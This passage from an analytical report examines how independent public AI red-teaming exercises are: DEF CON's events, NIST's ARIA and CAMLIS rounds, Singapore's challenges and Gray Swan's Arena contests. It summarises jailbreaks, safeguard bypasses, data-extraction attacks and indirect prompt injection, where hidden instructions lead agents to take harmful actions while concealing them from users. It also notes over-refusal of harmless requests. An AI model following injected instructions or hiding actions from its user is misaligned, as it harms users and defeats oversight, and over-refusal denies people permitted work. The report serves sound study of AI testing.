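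However, anonymity had a real benefit. Storchan and colleagues called the event the first public red-teaming of closed models that users reach through a programming interface, and a demand for named results might well have left it with fewer models or none. The eight companies were rivals, and few companies would want to finish last in a public ranking in front of thousands of hackers, the press and visiting officials. Cattell, Carson and Chowdhury wrote in *Growing the Community of AI Hackers with the Generative Red Team* that observers were coming from the White House, two US federal agencies and the EU.

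Anonymity may also have made vendors more willing to submit less filtered models. A company that expects a public ranking has a strong incentive to submit its most heavily filtered build, but some vendors at DEF CON sent research models with little safety training. A rule requiring the 2023 results to name vendors would therefore probably have changed which models they sent. Organisers who want fair named comparisons would also have to specify which version is tested, for instance by testing only what ordinary customers can buy on a given day.

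### How independent the analysis was

Storchan and colleagues state that their analysis "was conducted in an independent manner". In the same passage they disclose that the authors came from Humane Intelligence and the companies Cohere and Google, and that all the civil society, government and corporate partners received the report in advance for review. Cohere and Google had supplied models. Two other authors, Chowdhury and Sven Cattell of AI Village, had organised the event, so they were assessing their own work.

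Humane Intelligence also had a commercial interest. Both 2023 press releases describe it as providing staff to AI companies that want their products reviewed before release. The releases don't show that any of the eight vendors was a client, but they were clearly in the market it wanted to serve.

None of this proves that a company altered a finding. Vendor employees know how the systems work, and advance review can catch errors and give a company time to repair a flaw. The anonymous data also weakened the motive to interfere, since no result could embarrass Cohere or Google by name. But the companies still shared an interest in how chatbots as a group were perceived, and some of the findings are relevant to that. Storchan and colleagues reported that the models, unlike social media algorithms, did not radicalise users further when given aggressive content, and that users may accidentally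 steer a model into a biased answer.

Chowdhury saw the second finding as a problem with the chatbots, though it could also be read as blaming users. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports her view that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm a user's mistaken beliefs. This criticism of the products remained after the partners' review.

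The authors may well have worked freely on the data they had, but the event as a whole seems to have been a joint project. Vendors chose the model versions, helped design the tasks, employed some of the authors and read the draft. Adan and colleagues' definition of independence rules out undue influence. It is hard to judge whether the vendors' involvement amounts to that, because the summary has no information on whether any partner asked for changes or got them. The authors could have removed most of the doubt by publishing the partners' comments with the report.

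### One open model in 2024

The organisers of the next event accepted some of these criticisms and added another. AI Village warned participants that a vendor can dismiss a single bad answer as statistically irrelevant, because a chatbot's answers vary at random. In the abstract of a 2024 talk, which tl;dr sec reproduced, Cattell called the first event "misnamed". In his view, much of what people call red-teaming, such as testing for bias, is not red-teaming because it involves no adversary.

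Generative Red Team 2, held in August 2024, tested only OLMo, one of the most open language models. The Allen Institute for AI had published both OLMo and WildGuard, the filter that accompanied it. Participants had to find a "flaw", meaning behaviour outside the purpose and limits set out in the model's documentation (its "model card"), and submit a written report showing that the failure was systematic. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 people took part and prepared 200 reports. Judges assessed each report on its importance, its evidence and whether the behaviour contradicted the documentation, and paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

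CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) described the second event as "less flashy and more procedural" than the first, and welcomed the extra rigour. CSET had some connection to the event, since one of its research fellows won the prize for the best single submission, as he explained in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*.

The vendor had more power than in 2023 in one respect, because its own staff sat on the panel that accepted or rejected reports. The panel consisted of people from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, with help from volunteers and software firms. AI Village had announced that independent experts would settle disputes, but McGregor and colleagues describe volunteers who took the participants' side in discussions with the panel, which is a weaker check than an outside ruling. Nine of the paper's thirteen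 authors worked for the two institutes, so this account comes largely from the people whose model and decisions it describes.

The panel changed the rules during the event. On the first day it began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt, alongside $500 for proof of a systematic failure. By that evening so many people were submitting jailbreaks that it stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer complained about both the original standard and the later change, but went on to win $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues think the small prizes kept people going long enough to learn the harder task. Stopping those payments for jailbreaks was probably sensible, since participants could mass-produce them. Still, a company could easily abuse a vendor panel's power to tighten the standard when claims pile up.

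Even this open event had a problem with the model version. While reading the reports, the panel discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than the panel expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, the system sent it back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, rather than blocking it, and OLMo did not always follow the instruction. Participants could not see this setting, even though OLMo's weights were public. Many of their reports therefore described a weakness in how the organisers had joined the two parts, and someone who installed OLMo and WildGuard differently might get different results.

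Judging flaws against the model card's claims created a subtler problem. One participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The model card's broad claims seemed to allow this use, although another document that participants had not received ruled it out. The panel accepted the report and amended the card to exclude legal advice, which warned users but did not change the model's behaviour. A vendor can therefore resolve a flaw report by narrowing its claims, and a vendor that claims little from the start is hard to fault. The organisers avoided this problem in 2024 by deliberately writing ambitious claims for people to disprove, but a company selling a product would have an incentive to claim less.

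McGregor and colleagues could report all of this because the 2024 event kept unusually complete records. The software stored every prompt and answer, so participants could not show only the failures. AI Village promised to publish every report, appeal and answer immediately afterwards, and the panel posted its standard replies and the changes to the model card online. Readers know the model's name and can run it themselves, as with OpenAI's gpt-oss contest a year later, and they can dispute particular rulings. The 2023 judges were nominally more independent, but readers had much less information for checking their rulings.

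This arrangement made the 2024 event less relevant to commercial models. AI Village itself described the planned target as "smallish", and what participants learned about it does not show how the leading commercial chatbots of that year behaved. Attendance fell by more than three-quarters, although the harder task may explain much of that. The Allen Institute also had little to lose, since it had already given away what a commercial vendor would want to protect. The event shows that a vendor can let the public watch it judge complaints about its own model, but not whether a company with trade secrets and market share to defend would agree to the same terms.

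### Whose interests public red-teaming serves

In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues asked what the public gets from taking part in these events. The research institute Data & Society published the study in February 2025 with the nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. The researchers interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public events, including DEF CON's in 2023. The alliance had helped to host the DEF CON event, so some of the criticism comes from people with a stake in that event. So few interviews can show which concerns exist but not how common they are.

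Their main complaint is that the public gets to examine systems only after companies have built them, and has no say in whether or how to build them. Singh and colleagues ask whether the public in these events is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". A community college student who had taken part at DEF CON told them she valued the chance to make AI development fairer, but worried that people might hand over personal information without understanding it, and that behind the friendly image companies were "just harvesting data". The 2023 terms give that worry some support, since volunteers supplied thousands of test conversations and the companies could use them first. Storchan and colleagues suggested that vendors could use the dataset as a benchmark, but vendors could equally train on it, which would spoil it as a test.

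The set tasks also determined what participants looked for. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that a list of known harms helps testers be thorough, but that they then rely on it even when asked to go beyond it. A committee that included the vendors drew up the 2023 list. A student from a small town in India found a failure by asking a model about her home town, about which it evidently had no information. Such local knowledge is one of the better reasons to invite the public, because a company's own staff would be unlikely to think of that question.

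Participants did gain something. Another student wanted more people from his community to have the same chance, and several spoke of learning from those around them. One security practitioner thought that making a chatbot say anything at all was a good lesson in not trusting it. These benefits were close to what the hosts had wanted. Cattell and colleagues said they built the 2023 event to increase the number of people who know how to evaluate language models. Anonymous results and short sessions did little harm to that aim, but they became a problem when officials presented the event as independent scrutiny of the companies.

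Singh and colleagues help to explain how two meanings of independence became mixed. In auditing, independence means having no conflict of interest with the company under examination. Traditional red-teaming has a looser standard, "independence of mind", and aims to improve the organisation. Vendors could help to design the 2023 event and still meet the red-teaming standard, but not the auditing one.

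Both standards require somebody to act on the findings, and the practitioners were sceptical that this would happen. Companies rarely told the consultants who tested their models what they had changed as a result. Volunteers at the 2023 challenge knew even less, since the public results did not show whose model they had broken. Those who found flaws in OLMo in 2024 could at least see from the revised model card which of its claims the institute had withdrawn.

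## Government-run exercises: the unpublished US report and Singapore's challenges

At DEF CON in 2023, the White House supported an event that nonprofits and vendors had designed together. In autumn 2024, government bodies in the United States and Singapore hosted their own exercises, both with Humane Intelligence as a partner. A government agency does not sell the models it tests, so it loses no customers when one fails. But its staff answer to politicians, and it may have policies or industries to protect. Singapore published its results within two months of the last test. The US exercise had two rounds. The second tested real products, but the report on it was never published.

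### How the US exercise found its systems and testers

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, is the US government's measurement laboratory. Its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) studies how to test AI systems under realistic conditions. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe the first red-teaming round, held online in September and October 2024, in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. Several of them worked for Humane Intelligence, so this is the organisers' own account. The round was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled.

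The participants attacked three language models in three scenarios, trying to make a television guide give away plots, a meal planner ignore dietary needs and a travel adviser invent facts. These tasks stood in for more serious ones, with plot spoilers replacing private or dangerous information, so NIST could publish a successful attack without helping anyone do harm.

In its FAQ on the programme, NIST (2024) explained that as a neutral party it tests only what owners submit. In orientation slides, it asked vendors for one application per scenario, "tuned to the scenario". This treats all vendors alike but lets them choose the model version. A vendor can prepare an application for a task it knows in advance, or stay away if it expects a bad result. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025).

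One strength of the scoring was that an application broke the rules if it withheld permitted information, as well as if it gave out forbidden information. A system that refused everything would therefore have failed, unlike in Anthropic's 2024 bounty. Trained annotators judged the conversations, but they often struggled even on such simple tasks. In 111 of 741 uncalibrated judgments in the appendices that NIST (2025) published, they could not tell whether an application had broken the rules. Those figures also cover scripted prompts and ordinary use, so they don't give a success rate for the red-teamers.

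The second round took place in person on 24–26 October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security in Arlington, Virginia. Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024) reported that Humane Intelligence had invited vendors of workplace software to "donate access" to their models. The organisers assessed the vendors' applications. They drew the testers from the 30 highest scorers online, though press accounts put the number of researchers present at about 40.

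The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* lists systems from four vendors in the exercise: Meta's language model Llama, the AI modelling platform Anote, Synthesia's generator of video avatars and a security product from Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco. Two teams tried to produce harmful output in six categories taken from AI 600-1, NIST's own guide to the risks of generative AI. They also had to judge whether the guide was useful for red-teaming.

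One tester with a humanities doctorate described the event in the blog post *Red Teaming 2*. The testers worked together instead of competing. This tester talked with officials from NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House science office, and with engineers from Microsoft, Meta and other developers. Company engineers could therefore learn about the flaws during the event.

### The missing report

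The testers found 139 new ways to get round the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder, which drew on an investigation by *WIRED*. Some of the systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. Without the report, outsiders cannot tell how the organisers counted the 139, how many were serious, how many affected each of the four products or whether vendors fixed them.

The same tester later wrote, in a post called *unofficial publication*, that "the report we wrote" had never appeared. The tester noted that it was January 2025 at the time, the month Donald Trump returned to the presidency, and told readers to draw their own conclusions. Several people familiar with the matter told *WIRED* that officials had held the report back to avoid a clash with the incoming administration. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment.

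There is good evidence that the report existed and was not published. The evidence about why is weaker, because it comes from unnamed people who do not all agree. One participant suspected hostility to work on diversity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government had shifted its attention to weapons of mass destruction. The Decoder's account mentions no written order. If officials did act before the inauguration, they were guessing what their next superiors would dislike and needed no instruction from a politician. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too, so the problem may not be limited to one party.

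NIST also had a more ordinary conflict of interest, because the exercise tested its own guide as well as the vendors' products. Participants reportedly found some of the guide's categories too vague to use. The guide was also politically contested. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI action plan called for red-teaming much like that at CAMLIS, but it also ordered NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" from its AI risk framework. A host that assesses its own work has a reason to be cautious about the findings, though nobody has reported that embarrassment about the guide played a part in the report going unpublished.

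Unfixed flaws in real products could have justified delaying publication and removing the 139 methods, but they do not explain why the participants' assessment of the already public guide also had to stay private.

### What has come out since

Kennedy and colleagues presented both rounds at a CAMLIS workshop in 2025. In their paper, they name NIST as the partner in the online round but attribute the in-person round to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner", although press accounts had by then linked that round to NIST. They describe in the paper how CAMLIS worked and leave the findings for the talk.

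On 13 November 2025, about a year after the online round, NIST published the pilot report by Amironesei and colleagues. It covers the three practice scenarios, not the office software. It gives example scores for three applications, called A, B and C, whose red-teaming scores ranged from 2.88 to 3.55 on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. NIST warns that readers cannot compare these scores because each application had a different task. The meal planner did worst on NIST's own scripted prompts, with 6.30, and in all three examples the overall score equals the worst score from the three kinds of test. NIST decided only after testing which of the annotators' and testers' answers would count towards the measure. That may be reasonable in a pilot, but preregistration exists to prevent it in tests where someone has a stake in the result.

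The US government still does this kind of work. NIST issued a planning manual for ARIA-style tests on 18 September 2026, and its AI centre, CAISI, published lessons from a commercial contest in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. NIST released the round of the 2024 exercise that used harmless tasks and unnamed vendors, but kept the round with real products private. Political caution could explain this, but so could ordinary caution about naming companies and exposing flaws.

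### What the US contract promised

NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement*, the standard contract for vendors in the programme, gives them no editorial control. NIST may publish the anonymised conversations, the scores and its own analysis at its discretion. A vendor may leave on 30 days' notice but cannot take back data NIST has already collected.

Vendors kept other advantages. Their applications ran on their own servers, which protected their trade secrets. The contract required each application to start every session in the same state throughout the project, but NIST had no access to the servers and so had to trust vendors to comply. Vendors could also record the conversations, and no clause forbids them from training on the results. The contract limits the programme to exploratory research, so nobody could use the findings for regulation or certification.

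The main gap was in NIST's own commitments. NIST said in its 2024 FAQ that evaluation results "are made publicly available". Under the contract, however, NIST only "may" publish, there is no deadline, and the testers are not parties. NIST could therefore have withheld all results without breaking the contract. The terms at CAMLIS may have been different, but they evidently did not ensure that the report was published.

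### Singapore's 2024 challenge

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both regulates and promotes the technology industry, hosted Singapore's challenge. According to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), participants came from nine countries, with 54 taking part in Singapore in November 2024 and 308 online in December. They looked for cultural stereotypes in the models' answers, in English and in Asian languages. The organisers told them to behave like ordinary users, so the exercise measured everyday bias more than resistance to attack.

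IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) names the four models as Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya 23 and SEA-LION, from the national programme AI Singapore. The organisers used codenames during the test so that a company's reputation would not influence the testers. Unlike this report, the 2023 DEF CON data never gave readers the models' names.

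The model versions are less certain. The University of Tokyo's *Event Report*, by two authors from the Japanese side, lists Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, a later Aya model and a "Claude 3.4". The official list is more likely to be right, since testers were not supposed to know the versions. But if the Japanese account is correct about Llama, the tested model was one-seventieth of the size given in the official list. A published log of the exact versions would show which account is right.

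Judges accepted about 60% of submissions in both rounds, 1,335 of 2,209 in person and 1,887 of 3,104 online. The main findings were that 86.1% of the accepted in-person cases needed only one prompt and 69.4% were in a regional language. The contest rules probably raised both of these percentages.

Testers earned three points for succeeding with one prompt and one point if they needed three prompts, because IMDA wanted short examples for a future benchmark. Many would therefore have tried hardest to succeed with one prompt. IMDA's staff scored the English answers, and an annotator appointed for each country scored the rest. According to the Japanese account, that annotator was the sixth member of the country's delegation, and delegations competed for team prizes. IMDA's figure of about 30 successes per person supports the claim that annotators belonged to the delegations, since it is correct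 only if 45 of the 54 people were testers. Annotators who marked their teammates generously would have raised the regional languages' share of successes even if the models were equally biased in every language.

IMDA acknowledges that testers' language skills affected the split, and calls the results indicative. According to the University of Tokyo account, delegations from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and India found it easier to get harmful answers in English. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* breaks the successes down by language and type of bias but not by model, so its readers know which models took part but cannot tell which did badly.

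The government released the report on 11 February 2025 alongside other initiatives at an AI summit in France, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore New AI Safety Initiatives Announced Including the Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025). This was only 53 days after the online round closed, and Singapore's AI safety institute had announced the month of release in advance.

### The 2026 round on data leakage

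For the second challenge, on 19–21 January 2026, IMDA brought more than 80 testers from 14 countries to Singapore. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), they had three hours to extract hidden data from seven simulated applications, including a vending machine assistant and a coding assistant. They worked on all seven in English for half the time and in a regional language for the other half. Each tester had to find a unique string of text, so success no longer depended on an annotator's opinion.

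The applications used two named models, Google's Gemma 3 and a version of SEA-LION that AI Singapore had built on Gemma. Anyone can download both, so neither developer could replace the tested version. The organisers supplied the surrounding instructions and filters, and deliberately made some of them weak. The results therefore show how such applications can fail, but very little about the security of Google's own products.

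Every tester got data out of at least one application in each language, and six people solved all seven puzzles in both. IMDA sorted the attacks into four categories. In two of them, attacks succeeded clearly more often in regional languages than in English, at 52.54% against 21.59% and 58.90% against 48.15%. In the third, the gap was less than one percentage point, and in the fourth, attacks succeeded more often in English, at 37.56% against 26.26%.

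IMDA concluded that English safeguards do not protect applications well enough in other languages. The figures partly support this but do not reliably show the size of the problem. Each country used only one of the two models for its regional half, and the published rates do not separate the models, so some of the difference between languages may be a difference between models. Testers also met the same puzzles twice, so practice helped them in whichever half came second. The most striking comparison comes from one person, who needed 58 attempts in English and one in Khmer. IMDA's preliminary findings, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), give the 58 as techniques, not attempts.

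The full report came out in June 2026, about five months after the event. This was slower than in 2024, but IMDA had already released the preliminary findings and promised the rest by the end of the year.

### Whose interests the Singapore hosts had

IMDA's 2026 partner, Terra Systems, is a private security provider, as GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) notes. It builds and tests AI systems for Singapore's public sector and companies. The report advises developers to add filters, classifiers and repeated testing, and a firm in Terra's business stands to gain if they do. The advice may be sound, but Terra had a commercial reason to find weaknesses, the opposite of a vendor's incentive.

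The state's own model raises a different problem, because AI Singapore supplied a model in both rounds and was also the partner institute for Singapore's testers. Testers did not know which model they were testing, which limited any favouritism. The organisers could still have presented the results favourably, and readers could check for this only with results for each model.

Both rounds also produced findings that suited the host. If AI systems protect people less well in Asian languages, Singapore has a stronger case for regional testing and a regional model. Its prompt publication therefore shows that a government host can keep its promises when the findings suit it. Neither round tested how IMDA would handle a report that embarrassed its own government, which is reportedly the kind of pressure American officials faced.

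### Which controls a contract could have fixed

| Exercise | Model version | Access terms | Data | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA online round, 2024 | Vendors, on their own servers | NIST, though vendors could leave | NIST, with vendors free to keep their own logs | NIST, at its discretion |
| CAMLIS, 2024 | Vendors offered products and organisers assessed the applications | Humane Intelligence and its government partner | Unclear | Apparently the government partner |
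| Singapore, 2024 | Organisers, with the vendors' agreement | IMDA and Humane Intelligence | The organisers | IMDA |
| Singapore, 2026 | Organisers, using two downloadable models | IMDA and Terra Systems | The organisers | IMDA |

Publication would have been the easiest control to fix at CAMLIS. The government partner could have agreed to publish within, for example, 120 days, which would have given vendors time to repair their products. If it missed the deadline, Humane Intelligence and the testers could have been allowed to release a version without the attack methods. A later administration could still have refused to publish, but it could not have kept the findings private by doing nothing. Officials are more likely to accept such a clause before an event, when nobody knows what the testers will find. In the online round, the same clause would have replaced NIST's "may" with a duty to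 publish.

Contracts could also have specified which version was tested. ARIA's contracts could have required testing the product on sale instead of one tuned to the test, and recording any change during the project. In 2024 Singapore could have required vendors to confirm the exact version for publication, which would have prevented the conflicting lists. In 2026 the versions were clear, but terms on data were missing. IMDA and Terra could have committed to releasing the simulated applications and the results for each model, so that others could repeat the test.

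ARIA also needed a ban on training with the test conversations, or at least a requirement to disclose such training. The access terms needed fewer changes because the hosts set most of them in all four exercises, and vendors had little power to narrow them once testing began.

A contract binds only the vendors that sign it. NIST tests what owners submit, and the UK institute also relies on companies' consent to examine some models before release. Singapore did not need companies' consent in 2026 because it used models that anyone can download, but it had to leave out the leading commercial systems, whose makers do not offer them for download.

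## Gray Swan's Arena: contests run by a firm that the tested companies pay

Unlike the hosts of Singapore's 2026 exercise, Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh security company, gets access to the leading commercial models, including some not yet on sale, and offers the public prize money for breaking them. Several of the companies whose models it tests help pay for the prizes and also use Gray Swan to test their models privately.

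### What Gray Swan sells

Gray Swan's first public contest, in September and October 2024, drew 631 participants and offered $40,000. The firm then set up a permanent contest website, the Arena. By December 2026 it had held 19 contests and paid more than $1 million in prizes, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, its public record of test results.

The firm also runs private contests for AI companies, in which vetted testers sign non-disclosure agreements (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Its other products include Shade, which attacks models automatically, and Cygnal, which monitors and protects AI systems in use. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale*, a sales page for AI developers, offers findings "you can cite in system cards, safety reports, and regulatory submissions". System cards are reports that companies publish about new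 models. The page does not require customers to cite unfavourable findings. Eleven recent system cards, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, name Gray Swan as a security evaluator, according to RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure*.

Gray Swan sells to AI companies, which would like their models to do well, and to businesses that use AI, which have more reason to buy protection if the models do badly. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (2026), Gray Swan researcher Dziemian's summary of one contest, ends with an invitation to book a product demonstration. Gray Swan also has a personal tie to OpenAI, which appointed Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, to its board in 2024.

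### The 2025 challenge with the UK institute

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan held a contest with the UK's AI Security Institute. The 22 models acted as agents, using simulated software tools to carry out tasks. Participants tried to make them break their rules in 44 ways, such as opening another patient's medical records. Gray Swan reported 1.8 million attempts and about 62,000 successes, and awarded $171,800 to 161 people (Gray Swan, 2025).

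The UK institute was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other AI companies added to the prizes. The institute also helped calibrate the automated judge and ruled on all appeals that needed a human decision. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, co-judged the contest. So no vendor had the power over scoring that Anthropic has in its own contests.

Gray Swan's contest rules, *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, set two other terms that compare well with those of the vendors' own bounties. Testers had to keep their attacks private for only 30 days after the event, whereas OpenAI's biology testers need permission to publish. The rules also set aside $10,000 for people who caught models refusing harmless requests. But the ranking of models counted only successful attacks, so a model that refused too much could still place well.

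Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning on, came first because only 1.47% of attempts against it succeeded. Meta's Llama 3.3 came last, at 6.49%. Every model failed on all 44 behaviours, so the ranking shows only how often attacks worked and doesn't mean any model was safe. The five leading testers each finished with 924 different successes and were ranked by speed. Breaking 21 models on all 44 behaviours gives 924 successes, so the leaders had probably achieved every success available.

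The contest's overall success rate depends on how it is calculated. Pooling every attempt gives about 3.5%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the later paper by Gray Swan and the UK institute, reports an average of 12.7%, presumably because it averages the rates for different tasks. A company could quote whichever figure suited it.

### Seven models without names

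During the contest, testers saw only codenames and risked disqualification if they tried to identify a model. Afterwards, Gray Swan named 15 of the 22 models and kept the other seven anonymous "upon lab request". Gray Swan named all eight models with the lowest success rates, which came from Anthropic or OpenAI. The seven anonymous models ranked between ninth and eighteenth.

Zou and colleagues disclosed more, listing eight developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Amazon, xAI, Meta, Cohere and Mistral. None of the 15 named models came from Google or Amazon, so all of those two companies' models must have been among the seven unnamed ones. The public therefore could not identify the results of Google DeepMind, a sponsor, when the ranking came out.

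The companies may have had a good reason. A company can reasonably object to a contest revealing its next product, especially with a poor score, and Zou and colleagues wrote that several of the models were not yet on sale. They later tested 19 models on the best attacks, including every contest model that was public by then and at least two newcomers. So at most 17 of the original 22 were public by then, and at least five were not.

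The timing of the companies' requests for anonymity matters, but Gray Swan's account doesn't date them. If the companies asked before the contest, they were setting a condition for supplying an unreleased model, but if they asked after seeing the scores, they were using editorial control over an unwelcome result. Firms that supply unreleased models could instead agree to publication at launch, which would protect the secret without hiding the result permanently.

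### Who received the attack data

Gray Swan gave the sponsoring AI companies the full set of attacks so that they could test their next models. It did not say whether other developers would get the same data. Zou and colleagues then picked 4,700 of the attacks for a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing models. They said they would keep a private leaderboard to stop developers from preparing for known attacks, but the sponsors had been promised the full set, which included those 4,700.

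Sponsors could use the data to fix weaknesses that real attackers might find, or merely to train their models to do well on the benchmark. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which a sponsor had done without a fresh set of attacks, which is a good argument for holding new contests.

### The contest that Anthropic proposed

Gray Swan changed its rules on data for a later contest on indirect prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them without its user's knowledge. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes over three weeks. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took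 a harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer.

Attempts succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%, or about 60 of 12,000) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%, or nearly 1,700 of 19,600). With this many attempts, chance cannot explain the gap.

Dziemian and colleagues report that Anthropic proposed the contest and advised on its design, and that Meta helped develop the scenarios. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all commented on the paper and have employees among its authors. Anthropic came first in the contest, and Google, which has no employees among the authors, came last.

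That is uncomfortable, but it is weak evidence of bias. Meta helped with the scenarios, yet its own entry, SecAlign, did worse than the Claude and GPT models. Claude models had also led the 2025 challenge, where the UK institute ruled on appeals. A more plausible advantage for Anthropic is that it had tested the winning model, Claude Opus 4.5, with Shade, Gray Swan's own attack tool. Dziemian and colleagues cite that model's system card as an example of a developer's evaluation that used Shade. Such testing probably makes a model safer in general, but it may help most against the kinds of attack that Gray Swan knows.

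The model versions tested also affect how far the ranking applies. Gray Swan asked vendors to turn off the separate filters that some of them run by default. It also switched off extended reasoning in ten of the 13 models to be fair to models without it. These choices made it easier to compare the underlying models, but customers usually buy a model with its filters. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the success rates as measures of security in real use.

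The choice of Gemini model also mattered, because Google would have looked much better with its newer one, though still behind Anthropic. After the contest, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on the 13 models and two others. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest, and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5.

Gray Swan's figures for a single model vary widely with the test. Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5% attack success rate covers every attempt in the contest, including those by beginners. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark in which a single "very strong" attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten tries and 63% with 100. The 63% figure is more relevant than the 0.5% to a buyer who expects persistent attackers.

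This time each participating AI company received only the attacks on its own models and on downloadable, open-weight models. The UK institute and CAISI received the full set. Gray Swan kept some attacks back for future tests this way, although a company could still train against the attacks on its own models. The public received the software for running the test and 95 attacks on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen, none of which worked on any closed model. Limiting the release of dangerous material is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking the scores of the leading commercial models.

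### What CAISI's name adds

CAISI says it contributed to the method of analysis and was to receive data from the contest, including the strategies participants used. Dziemian and colleagues add that CAISI and the UK institute commented on the scoring, the scenarios and the paper. Three CAISI employees are among the paper's authors. Neither account mentions CAISI helping to choose the models. Gray Swan owned the platform.

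A partner in that position can still help, because its specialists can spot a misleading calculation and do not lose a customer by pointing it out. With the full data, CAISI could recalculate every success rate and look for attempts missing from the published totals. It could not tell from the records whether a vendor had supplied a specially hardened version of its model. For that, it would need access to the model or a way to compare it with the product on sale.

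The public would benefit only if CAISI also published any disagreement. CAISI wrote that it would use the data to advise on future contests and improve its own measurements, but did not mention auditing this one. Its parent agency, NIST, was involved in the 2024 exercise whose report was never published, so readers have some reason to want a firmer assurance than CAISI's access to the data.

CAISI also had an interest in the results. In the same post, it recalled its earlier finding that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading American ones. In the contest, though, attacks succeeded more often against the American Gemini 2.5 Pro than against DeepSeek's model. CAISI's post reports that the 13 models "differed sharply" but does not give any model's result. The paper lists the results by model, so CAISI's employees put their names to a finding that fitted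 badly with the agency's earlier message.

The UK institute had a larger role in the 2025 challenge, where it paid for prizes and ruled on disputed successes. Because institutes' roles can differ in this way, "in partnership with a government institute" is a poor guide to independence unless the reader knows which decisions the institute made.

### Public rounds, private rounds and the 2026 contest

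On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with another contest on indirect prompt injection and a $300,000 prize fund, its largest so far. Kahn reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November.

Matt Fredrikson, the firm's chief executive, told Kahn that every model in the public Arena has guardrails, while some private contests use versions without them. There is a good safety reason for this, since a company that gave thousands of strangers an unguarded model could help some of them do harm. But it also means the public sees results only for models with guardrails. Findings about what the underlying model can do stay with the company and with testers who have signed secrecy agreements, unless the company chooses to release them.

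The word "guardrails" also leaves the version unclear, because a model can keep its safety training but run without its usual filters, as some did in the earlier contest. Gray Swan could clear this up by listing the filters active for each model.

In early December, the front page of Gray Swan's results tracker showed no result for the October contest. The firm took 33 days to publish its first results after the 2025 challenge, so this delay is not yet suspicious. But it can work faster, since the same page already had results for a contest that ran from 16 to 27 November. In that contest, success rates for the 24 models ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

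Comparisons between years are difficult because the testers change as well as the models. Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to test the leading models, since attacks on agents need more technical skill. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. A falling attack success rate may therefore mean that models have improved, that the best testers have stayed away, or both. The strongest performers can win invitations to Gray Swan's private work, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the firm.

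### Does the money bend the ranking?

A shared platform has advantages that a vendor's own contest lacks. Participants attack rival models in the same scenarios without knowing which company made each one. In the indirect injection contest, Gray Swan gave each participant a different set of codenames so that no model gained or lost from its place in the list. The sponsors also compete with each other, so favouring one would harm the others, and Gray Swan would have little to sell once they noticed.

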